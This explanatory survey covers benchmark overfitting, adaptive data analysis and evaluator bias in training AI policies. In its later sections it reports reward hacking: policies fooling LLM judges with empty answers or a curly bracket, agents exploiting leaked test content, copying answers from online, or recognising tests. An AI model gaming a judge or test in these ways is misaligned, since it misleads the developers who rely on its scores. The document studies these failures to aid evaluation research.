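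For ImageNet, n/m is only 50. Beyond 50 queries the limit grows like k/n, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a large false gain after thousands of queries. Feldman and colleagues therefore also attacked ImageNet directly, assuming that the attacker already has a model with about 75% accuracy. Their strongest attacks chose only among that model's top guesses for each image, and the best one overfitted by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. On a two-class test set of the same size, the coin-flip attack would gain about 10 points.

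The protection weakens when an attacker can narrow each item to two plausible answers. The random routers do this by choosing between two models.

### Analysts who forget

The worst-case analyst remembers every score and uses all of them equally well. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied analysts whose memory is more like a person's. They represent what the analyst knows as a list of numbers, h. After each answer a, the analyst updates h to ψ(h, a) and chooses the next query using only the updated list.

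A **progressive** analyst pays more attention to recent results. If two such analysts start with different memories and then see the same answer, the distance between their memories shrinks by a factor of λ, which is less than 1. With λ = 0.9, only 12% of an old difference is left after 20 more answers. For queries that each ask for one number, Zrnic and Hardt proved that an efficient mechanism can keep the error over t queries to the order of

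√(K·log t / n), with K = ln(1/(1 − λ))/ln(1/λ).

For λ = 0.9, K is about 22, whether the analyst asks a thousand questions or a million. As λ approaches 1, the bound approaches the usual √(t/n) for adaptive queries. A **conservative** analyst is instead influenced most by early results, and each later answer changes the memory less than the one before. The error then also grows only slowly with t.

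The proof replaces each analyst with one who uses only a limited number of answers and therefore has few rounds of adaptivity. It then shows that the two analysts behave almost identically. Gradient descent fits these definitions in several settings, which may help explain why it overfits less than would be expected from its many adaptive steps.

It is less clear whether a whole research field forgets in this way, because publications preserve old scores and anyone can average the predictions of old models. The majority vote on coin flips gives the first score as much weight as the last, so the theorem does not cover it.

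### Strategies that fit in a short message

In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang applied the description-length approach to finished models. They imagined a referee who knows the field but nothing that researchers have learned from the benchmark since it appeared. The shorter the message the referee needs to reproduce a model, the less the model can have overfitted.

It is hard to find such a referee among people, because experts can't forget what they have read. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, instead used AI agents running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. The agents wrote and ran their own code, and each new one started with no memory of earlier runs. The experiment covered eight datasets, including census records, images, film reviews and data for training a reward model.

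1. An explorer agent trains models for up to several hundred rounds. After each round it sees the model's exact score on a validation set, which has the role of the reused test set.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a compressor agent summarises the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
3. A reproducer agent receives only this message and the training data, and trains its own model.

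The messages mostly named a type of model and a few training settings. For 38 of the 41 records, the model built from a 32-token message scored within 5% of the explorer's model, or better. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate language modelling test, performance held up with 16 tokens but dropped sharply with eight.

The 5% criterion is lenient when accuracy is high. On the film reviews, the best model found with one-bit feedback reached 94.3%, so a score of 89.6% would meet the criterion. Agents with a blank message reached 91.1%, so a blank message would have been enough. The result for a synthetic gene expression dataset is more convincing, because a blank message led to 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for the best one-bit model, and the 32-token messages met the criterion at all four records.

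The formal guarantee is weak for messages of this length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the union bound over all messages of up to 32 tokens gives a margin of about 6 points for 50,000 validation examples and 20 points for 5,000. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues point out that most strings of 32 tokens would never occur as a message, so a bound that gave likely messages more weight would be tighter.

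### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also limited what the explorer could see of the validation set. Their version of the Ladder returns only one bit for each submission, indicating whether the model beat the best so far. Before the experiment began, they set limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements.

The first submission always counts as an improvement, so that result gives no information. By the seventh improvement, the six after the first could have fallen in at most C(49, 6) patterns, or about 14 million. With 5,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper inequality for yes-or-no outcomes reduces the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points across the five classification tasks, depending on the dataset and the stage of the run. Validation scores actually differed from scores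 on a separate holdout set by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

On all eight datasets, explorers that received one bit of feedback did at least as well on the separate holdout set as explorers that received exact scores. The agents mostly seem to have been choosing between strategies so different that the extra decimal places mattered little.

Bertran and colleagues also checked whether the compression test could detect overfitting. They gave the explorers the validation examples, with labels, and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which made memorising more rewarding. The explorers trained on validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints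 and at 6 of the other 64.

This kind of overfitting comes from direct access to the examples rather than repeated access to scores. Both of the team's methods also assume that the agent knows nothing else about the validation set. A language model that saw the examples during its original training could use them without any of that information passing through the message or the feedback.

### Noisy evaluation in research agents

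Earlier work on AI research agents had found what looked like serious overfitting. Many of these agents work on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle contests. They try many solutions and submit the one with the best validation score. In several studies, their results stopped improving or got worse during long runs.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) argues that the cause was usually noise. In the earlier systems, each agent split the data and calculated its own validation score, so solutions were often scored on different examples. Some won because of an easy split, and others because of a bug that produced a perfect score.

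AIRA2, an agent system built at Meta, uses a fixed split of the labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents never see the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program calculates every score. Up to eight agents at a time modify or combine earlier solutions for as long as 72 hours.

On 30 contests, Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the hidden, fixed evaluation with gains of 13.0 percentile points on the human leaderboards at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. The averages in their results table imply slightly larger gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points. Between 24 and 72 hours, performance rose from the 71.8th to the 76.0th percentile with the hidden, fixed evaluation but stayed at about the 56th without it.

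They then checked whether the agents had overfitted to the 10% of examples that guided the search. If so, choosing the final submission by its score on those examples should give worse results than choosing it by its score on the unused 10%. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising under both methods.

Comparing two solutions on different examples can add a lot of noise. Suppose each solution is right 80% of the time and is scored on 1,000 examples. If the examples are different, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the examples are the same, and the solutions are both right or both wrong on 95% of them, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. A search that repeatedly keeps the higher-scoring solution will therefore choose one because of luck much more often when the examples are different.

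The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixed split, because the new protocol also hid the labels and stopped agents from reporting their own scores. The protocol doesn't stop every shortcut either, since on another benchmark AIRA2 copied answers available online.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) provides newer evidence that points the same way. Its agents also worked on MLE-bench and never saw a test score. When an agent started from scratch for each attempt over 24 hours, the submission with the best validation score ranked 6.8 percentile points below the one that did best on the test set. When one agent worked in a single long session and reused its own validation code, the gap was 1.9 points. If reuse were the main problem, the second gap should have been larger. Part of each gap is unavoidable, because the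 submission that does best on the test set is also partly lucky.

Tuning can still do harm. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and others, who found that overfitting to validation data was common in automated hyperparameter searches. The overfitting was usually mild, but it sometimes led the search to settings worse than the defaults.

### How many scores the evidence covers

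These results are consistent with the worst-case theory, which describes an analyst who builds predictions directly from the scores. Researchers and agents in these studies mostly trained models on separate data and used the scores to choose between them. Many also submitted too few models for the worst case to be severe. With 50 exact scores, the coin-flip attack gains about 3 points on 5,000 two-class examples and 1 point on 50,000. A comparison with 50 submissions therefore can't show much overfitting, even if a skilled attacker made them.

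The explorers that saw exact scores over several hundred rounds faced a harder test, but their validation and holdout scores stayed close together. The attack would gain about 8 points from 300 scores on 5,000 two-class examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't report how many solutions each run evaluated, but they estimate that a conventional agent tries 1 to 20 a day on compute-heavy tasks. At that rate, eight agents would evaluate at most about 480 in three days.

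The image benchmarks have been used far more, with hundreds of published results on ImageNet and probably thousands of unpublished evaluations, but that use was spread over many research groups and years. Nearly all the studies also concern a single overall score, while the router attacks were helped most by scores on every criterion.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power. On 5,000 two-class examples, the coin-flip attack needs 5,000 exact scores to produce a false gain of 29 points. That is roughly ten times as many scores as an agent in these experiments would have collected.

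## Treating an AI policy as the adaptive analyst

Like ordinary analysts, the explorer agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments trained a model, read its score and tried something else. An AI policy in training goes through much the same loop of output, score and revision, although nobody has asked it to analyse data. The theory of adaptive data analysis applies to this loop once each part of the loop is matched to its counterpart in the theory.

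| Adaptive data analysis | An AI policy under evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sample | The evaluation items, such as prompts or coding tasks |
| Population | The distribution that the items come from |
| Query | One version of the policy |
| Answer | The score reported for that version |
| Mechanism | Whatever decides how much of the score to report |
| Analyst | The training or selection process, together with the policy |

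A policy can be treated as a query because the queries of Dwork and colleagues need only a function that gives each item a number between 0 and 1. For a policy, that number is the evaluator's score for its output on the item. If the policy's outputs are random, the number is the average score over its possible outputs.

The analyst has to include the training process because the policy rarely chooses its own successor. In reinforcement learning, an update rule turns scores into new parameters. In other setups, a program keeps whichever version scored highest, or the policy writes its own modifications. The theory requires only that something turns past answers into the next query, so there is no need to draw a line between the training process and the policy. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), which studies language models that search for high-scoring programs, likewise states that "the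 adaptive analyst is an LLM search loop".

AI agents also analyse data in the literal sense when they run hypothesis tests for researchers. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses how to control the rate of false positives in future studies when the agent's model, tools and decision rules change from one study to the next. A reusable holdout addresses a different problem, protecting one data set against many analyses.

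### Splitting the error into three parts

Let r be the evaluator's score, u the quality it should measure, S the sample and P the population. Let D be the **induced distribution**, the distribution of cases that results once a particular policy is in use. Write r(S) for the policy's average evaluator score on S, u(D) for its average quality on D, and so on. Then

r(S) − u(D) = [r(S) − r(P)] + [r(P) − u(P)] + [u(P) − u(D)].

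The left-hand side is the gap between the holdout score and the policy's true value in use. On the right, r(P) and u(P) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The identity therefore holds for any policy and any evaluator, provided r and u share a scale.

The first bracket is the sampling error, the second is the **evaluator bias**, and the third is the **shift**. Suppose a policy writes code and the evaluator is a test suite. The policy passes the tests on 84% of the holdout tasks and would pass them on 82% of all tasks from the same source. Only 75% of its programs for all tasks from that source are correct, because the tests miss some bugs. Once the policy is in use, people bring it harder tasks, and 70% of its programs are correct. The 14-point gap between 84% and 70% consists of 2 points of sampling error, 7 of evaluator bias and 5 of shift.

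The parts can also have opposite signs. A judge that is three points too strict would cancel three points of sampling error in the other direction, so a holdout score that matches the results in use doesn't show that each part is small. The split between bias and shift is partly a convention, since one could compare r with u on D instead of on P. The total would stay the same, but the split could change because an evaluator may make different mistakes on the cases that users bring.

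Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the evaluator's bias the signed proxy gap and applies the concept to training a model's weights, choosing among its outputs and revising its prompts. Wahi also points out that a large gap need not be misleading, because an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score still ranks outputs by true quality. The harm comes from errors that favour some behaviours over others, if the optimiser can reach those behaviours.

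Adaptive data analysis bounds only the sampling error. The transfer theorem compares each answer with the population average of a query about r, and it does not involve u or D. In the coding example, a mechanism with perfect accuracy would report 82%, which is still 12 points too high.

Using the same scores more cleverly cannot make up the difference. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies a standard argument about two indistinguishable worlds. An update to an AI agent is safe to deploy in one world and harmful in the other, but both worlds produce the same record of test results. Any rule that uses only this record deploys the update with the same probability p in both worlds and withholds it with the same probability q. The rule is wrong with probability p in the harmful world and q in the safe one. If it abstains 20% of the time, p and q add up to 80%, so it is wrong at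 least 40% of the time in one of the worlds.

Behera and Payal also built 272 such pairs in simulation, each running for 50 rounds with identical records. All nine decision rules they tried, including one based on a reused holdout set, made the same choices in both worlds of each pair. Fresh data on harm after the update did distinguish the two worlds. With up to 20,000 observations, a monitor reached the right decision in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs for every safe and every harmful case. They constructed the pairs to be indistinguishable from their records, so the experiment doesn't show how often real audits face this situation.

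### A guarantee against every analyst

The theory is unusually strong for the sampling error. Bassily and colleagues call a mechanism accurate only if its answers are reliable for any population and any analyst who asks at most k queries. This includes a policy that is superhumanly good at exploiting scores, a policy that wants to deceive its developers, and a blind random search. Because of the post-processing property, the guarantee on this part of the error holds regardless of a policy's skill or intent.

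However, the guarantee comes from the mechanism, so it doesn't cover a training loop that returns exact scores. Without a mechanism, the reassuring record of real benchmarks depends on how people and current agents happen to behave. For example, they build similar models and mostly ignore submissions that don't beat the best score. That record may not hold for a policy that searches harder or differently.

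Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the guarantee to AI systems that improve themselves. In each round of their method, REUSE, a language model proposes up to K modifications of the current system. REUSE compares each one with the current system on a fixed evaluation set, and the only feedback to the language model is which modification, if any, was adopted. The authors prove that, with probability 1 − α, every adopted modification is an improvement on the population "for every adaptive proposer" under two assumptions. The evaluation set must be independent of everything that shaped the search at the start, and it must influence the search afterwards only through the adoption decisions.

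The proof counts histories, much as the Ladder's does. If p adoptions have occurred before round t, there are C(t−1, p)·K^p possible histories, and REUSE divides the permitted error probability among all of them. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect therefore grows as rounds and adoptions accumulate. For example, with 10,000 pass/fail tasks, eight candidates per round, α = 0.05, and candidates whose results differ from the current system's on 10% of tasks, the formula of Sun and colleagues gives a minimum of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and about 3.2 points in round 200 after five adoptions.

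REUSE was tested on a program that classifies types of forest cover, with 200 rounds per run and evaluation sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes adopted under rival rules were not real improvements, while all of those adopted under REUSE were. REUSE's final systems were within 0.04 points of the best rivals, so the false adoptions seem to have done little lasting damage in this task, and the benefit of REUSE was knowing which gains were real.

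### How many examples a training run would need

Reinforcement learning produces far more scores than a leaderboard does. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a language model judge as the only source of reward. Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, which gave 256 scores per step and 76,800 per run.

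If all these scores came from one sample and we count each as the answer to a separate query, the square-root rule, n ≈ √k/α², gives 277/0.0025, or roughly 110,000 examples, for an error of 0.05. The rule omits constants and logarithms, which are large. For 100,000 queries and a margin of ten points, the best available formula for Gaussian noise requires about 100 times as many examples as the rule, and the same factor here would give about 11 million. Lyu and colleagues used 2,229 training problems for each run, so each problem came up about four times and received about 34 scores.

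The count of 76,800 queries is debatable, because each score is for one answer to one problem, whereas a statistical query asks for an average. If the training process received only the average score for each step, there would be 300 queries, and the bare rule would require about 7,000 examples. But a real training process receives every score without added noise, along with the problem it belongs to. Blanc's result on subsampling doesn't apply, because it relies on the analyst not knowing which example an answer came from. The figure of 110,000 therefore indicates the scale for a protected loop, and ordinary reinforcement learning has no such protection.

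Training adapts to its own items on purpose, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes the training reward for an estimate of performance on the population. That estimate should come from a holdout set, where the only scores that count as queries are those that have influenced something.

Testing a policy repeatedly on a holdout need not be adaptive. Lyu and colleagues set aside 100 evaluation problems and tested the policy on them every ten steps, but did not feed the results back into training, so the 30 or so versions they tested count as models fixed in advance. The margin of error for the best of them is 19 points, and would be 1.9 points with 10,000 problems. Adaptivity begins when a holdout score changes a later run, for example, when the developer responds to it by adjusting the learning rate or repairing the judge and then starts again.

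Training and held-out scores can diverge within a single run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a policy trained to write programs that an automatic verifier can prove correct. The run went through its training problems about 13 times and called the verifier an estimated 199,662 times. The reward on held-out validation problems was lower on average than the training reward, as one would expect from overfitting. The validation reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430, which slightly overstates the policy's performance because it is the best of many measurements on the same validation set.

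A separate theory covers training items. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the PAC-Bayes approach to bound the gap between average reward on the training prompts and average reward on the population they come from. The bound is looser the further training moves the model from a starting point fixed beforehand. It requires no mechanism between the policy and the scores. Like adaptive data analysis, it does not address whether the reward measures the right thing.

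### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Overfitting and Goodhart's law both describe a number that stops tracking its target once someone works to raise it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance beyond that sample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take the same view and write a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. For a trained model, M is the average score on the training sample, G is the average score on the population, and ξ is the sampling error.

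In the simplest case, the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an option's expected advantage on the goal is then its advantage on the proxy multiplied by Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). The same formula applies to a holdout set, where the discrepancy is sampling error. Suppose the true accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of one point, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of half a point. A model that scores two points above average on the holdout set has a true accuracy that is, on average, 1.6 points above the group's. With a holdout set four times as large, the figure is 1.9.

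Some alignment researchers reject the stronger claim that Goodhart's law and overfitting are the same thing. They consider Goodhart's law broader because its standard examples include adversaries who set out to break a proxy, and overfitting has no such adversaries. Adaptive data analysis weakens this argument a little, since the majority vote on coin flips is a deliberate attack whose only effect is overfitting. But an adversary can also exploit a flaw in the evaluator, and that flaw will remain when the test items are fresh.

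Experiments by Gao and colleagues support the broader reading. They optimised policies against a learned reward model and used a second, larger reward model as the true goal. The true score first rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. In the simple case above, the true score would have to keep rising with the learned score, so selection on that kind of noise can't explain the fall.

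Part of the disagreement is about what "overfit" means. Critics of benchmarks, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarises them, use it for building models that exploit artifacts in the data. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise count benchmark overfitting as a form of **reward hacking**, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what its developers intended. If an artifact is present throughout the population, a fresh test set contains it too, and the error is evaluator bias.

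Under the three-part identity, the role of overfitting depends on the goal. If the goal is the evaluator's average score on the population, Goodhart's law reduces to sampling error, and a larger or better protected sample fixes it. If the goal is true quality in use, overfitting is one of three ways to miss it, and a developer who treats all reward hacking as overfitting will collect more test data without fixing the other two. The three parts can still affect each other. A learned reward model is trained on a finite set of human judgements, and sampling error in that data becomes evaluator bias for the policy that trains against the model. Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation.

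### What has to hold beyond the theorem

Even with independent examples and a sound mechanism, a holdout score describes a policy's value in use only under four further assumptions:

1. **The evaluator measures the right thing.** Its average score must match true quality for the policies that training can reach, and not only for the ones that developers checked at the outset.
2. **Answers are the only channel.** Post-processing gives no protection against what a policy learns by other routes, such as its original training data. According to *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the task description itself can leak what the test contains, and leading models exploited such leaks without any prompt to cheat. Here even the bound on sampling error fails.
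3. **The population is fixed.** The theorems describe the distribution that the test items came from. A policy that changes what people ask of it, or how they behave, moves them to another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang object to tests on fixed data sets for this reason.
4. **The policy behaves alike on test items and in use.** A policy that can recognise a test, perhaps from the format of the prompt, may earn an accurate score for behaviour that no user will ever see.

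## Errors in the evaluator that more test data does not remove

Suppose a language model judge marks answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and on 60% of problems it accepts a single curly bracket as correct. A policy that gives this answer to every problem has a true accuracy of zero, but it scores 60%, give or take ten points, on a holdout set of 100 problems and 60.0% on a million problems.

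Every protection from the theory works as designed here. The policy scores about 60% on both the training problems and the holdout set, so Thresholdout returns the training score and uses no budget. A mechanism that adds Gaussian noise reports 60% plus a little noise, and a fresh sample gives 60% again. The transfer theorem holds because the query measures how often the judge accepts the policy's answer, not how often the answer is right. The sampling error is close to zero, but the evaluator bias is 60 points, and more test data would not reduce it.

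Lyu and colleagues found that a judge model that other researchers had trained to check mathematical answers accepted a single curly bracket as a correct answer to 63% of 471 problems. Hoeffding's 95% margin for 471 problems is 6.3 percentage points, which is far too small for sampling error to explain the flaw.

### How often judges accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a judging error that the researchers discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy ended up writing only short openers such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

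Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of reasoning problems, using ten empty or generic answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "solution" in several languages. The table compares how often each judge accepted these answers with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-checked answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst single case |
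|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The accuracies differ by about three points, but the acceptance rates range from 6% to 81%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found similar flaws using 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. On 77.9% of problems, one small mathematics model accepted a bare claim that the answer was correct. Verifiers that give only a verdict, with no written reasoning, accepted almost none of these answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that an answer can steer a verifier's reasoning text, which verdict-only verifiers don't produce.

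Some newer judges do much better. Lyu and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on 14 such answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each one on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the curly bracket on 84.7% of problems and almost never accepted the others. Its average is only about 6%, but that is misleading because a policy needs just one answer that works.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss these flaws because ordinary policies hardly ever give such answers. Before training, Lyu and colleagues' policy gave 19 of them in 174,760 attempts, or 0.01%, so a judge that accepted all 19 would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If training then leads the policy to answer every problem with a curly bracket, the same judge is wrong 63% of the time. Evaluator bias is an average over the policy's outputs, so it can change a lot even if the evaluator stays the same.

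### Rescoring to find the cause

A developer who distrusts a policy's high score can score the policy on fresh items with the same evaluator, which removes an advantage gained from sampling error. To remove an advantage gained from evaluator bias, the developer can score the policy's outputs on the original items with a better evaluator.

| Policy | Original score | Same evaluator, fresh items | Better evaluator, same items |
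|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 1,000 random labellings | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Curly bracket for every problem | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Code that passes an incomplete test suite | 84% | 82% | 77% |

In the coin-flip attack, the recorded labels are correct, so a better evaluator gives the same score of 60%. The last row shows the coding policy from the previous section. Its score had two points of sampling error and seven of bias, assuming the bias is the same on the holdout tasks as on the population. To remove both errors, the developer has to use the better evaluator on fresh tasks, which gives a score of 75%.

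The two tests can overlap. If a policy exploits mistakes that the evaluator makes only on particular holdout items, such as a coding task whose tests omit an important check, either kind of rescoring removes the advantage.

A better evaluator, such as a team of experts, is usually expensive, but it doesn't have to score everything. If the original evaluator errs only by accepting wrong outputs, then rescoring 500 randomly chosen outputs measures its bias to within about six percentage points with 95% confidence. The outputs have to come from the current policy, because the bias for an earlier version may be different. If the results guide further training, the rescored items need the same protection as any other holdout set.

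Huang and colleagues used this kind of rescoring during training. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and a verifier model that rechecked answers the rules rejected. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o score the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. With one fine-tuned verifier, the training reward agreed with GPT-4o's score for about 450 iterations. The training reward then surged, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end. The policy had begun to produce single symbols and long strings of gibberish. With the rules alone, or with the verifier before fine-tuning, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score.

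Rescoring with a second evaluator is only as reliable as that evaluator, and it will show no bias if both evaluators have the same flaw. GPT-4o agreed closely with human markers on 1,000 ordinary answers, but with the prompt that Zhao and colleagues used, it accepted some generic answers on up to half of the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a case in which a policy's outputs fooled both the training judge and the trusted judge. It recommends reporting a trusted score next to the training reward and measuring the evaluator's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

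### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Many evaluator errors do little harm. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and these rates are the same for every kind of answer. A policy with a true accuracy of u then has an expected score of

0.10 + (1 − 0.10 − 0.20)·u = 0.10 + 0.70·u.

If an evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a policy that is right 50% of the time scores 45%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 52%. The better policy still scores higher, and anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true accuracy from the score. But this calculation fails for a policy that answers with a curly bracket and scores 60%, giving it a true accuracy of 71%.

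According to Gupta and Joshi, training outcomes depend more on whether a policy can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. In one study they review, researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. However, another model collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed. In a different study, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy dropped to 0.6%, from 85.6% with a correct checker.

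### Why strong selection can make things worse

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ, so M = G + ξ. Each error belongs to a particular output, so selecting for high M also selects for high ξ. They study what happens to G among the top-scoring candidates as selection becomes stricter. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, which describe how quickly large values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law, under which the chance of exceeding x might fall only like 1/x³, has a heavy one.

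Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Suppose also that the error is always at least 0.01 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.01/x)³. The error's standard deviation is then below 0.009, and the measure's correlation with quality is 0.9996, which few real evaluators approach. The last column replaces the power-law error with a normal one of the same standard deviation.

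| Share of candidates kept | Average quality, power-law error | Average quality, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 52% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Top 1.5% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Top 1 in 560,000 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Top 1 in 89 million | 0.56 | 1.00 |

To be in the top 1 in 560,000, a candidate needs a measured score of at least 1.5. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least 0.5 to reach that score, while a worthless one needs at least 1.5. Under the power law, the perfect candidate is 27 times as likely to get the error it needs. For the top 1 in 89 million, the threshold is 5, and the two candidates need errors of at least 4 and 5. The perfect candidate is then only about twice as likely to reach the threshold, so quality hardly affects which candidates are selected. As the threshold rises further, the quality of the selected candidates approaches that of random ones.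 Under a normal error, the better candidate's advantage instead grows without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart's law" for cases where further selection stops helping and "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where it does harm. Normal errors produce a very weak effect, in which the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks to zero extremely slowly. With an exponential error, whose tail is heavier than a normal error's but lighter than a heavy-tailed one's, average quality levels off below its maximum. A heavy-tailed error is harmless if the goal has a still heavier tail, because the highest scores then mostly come from real quality.

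They derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. When the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. For the table above, the rule gives a limit of 3%, but average quality peaks at around the top 1%.

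The model assumes that errors are independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. When the goal (here, quality) and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection, even though its correlation with the measure among the top candidates still vanishes. In this case, which the paper calls benign, dependence changes only how fast the goal rises. In the earlier example of models chosen by holdout score, each extra point of score brought 0.8 points of quality. With the same variances, a covariance of 0.25 between quality and error lowers this to 0.71, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1.

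Heavy-tailed errors do more damage when they depend on the goal. In their second case, the goal is light-tailed and never negative, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Under strong selection, the average value of the goal then falls to zero, its lowest possible value, whereas independent heavy-tailed errors only return it to its average before selection. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the damage does not depend only on how heavy the tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the expected goal can fall without limit when errors depend on it, even if the average error is zero at every value of the goal.

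They also give a simulated example of a system that recommends content. The measure used to score the system underestimates how much past recommendations change a user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The highest true score available was 56,539.

Tail models describe learned reward models with unbounded scores better than they describe yes-or-no judges, which can be wrong by at most one point per answer. But a judge that accepts curly brackets as an answer still has the harmful kind of dependence between error and answer quality, because its largest errors occur on worthless answers. Selection by this judge's scores favors a policy that solves no problems but scores 60% over an honest policy that solves 40% and is scored correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi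 call for measuring how common heavy tails are in real applications.

### Whether more training data repairs the evaluator

A learned evaluator inherits the sampling error in its own training data, so one might object that more judgements would remove its bias.

The objection is right about the kinds of output that the training data contains, and Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for it. Qwen2.5-7B accepted their ten empty answers 12.6% of the time. After other researchers fine-tuned the same model on 160,000 judged answers, it accepted the empty answers 1.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 openings of solutions to the training data, each cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong, and the rate fell to 0.1%. None of the ten empty answers was in the added data, and the new judge agreed with human markers as well as GPT-4o did.

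A low average error guarantees little about rare outputs. Suppose an evaluator is wrong on 1% of the outputs its data describes, and one kind of output makes up 0.01% of those outputs. It could be wrong about every output of that kind, and those mistakes would be only a hundredth of its errors. At the rate Lyu and colleagues measured, a developer would need about 920,000 randomly chosen answers to collect 100 empty ones.

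Training a policy against the evaluator makes such outputs common. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation leads to reward hacking by pushing a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. The new policy's outputs come from a different distribution than those of the earlier policy on which the evaluator was trained, so a guarantee for the old distribution does not carry over, however many examples support it.

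Developers can respond by collecting data on the new outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for tokens that fooled judges and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. This reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers during training from an average of 655 to 42, and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs after adding a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited, and both times the policy exploited a different pattern.

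Repairing the evaluator can be enough when its flaw is narrow. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led a language model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

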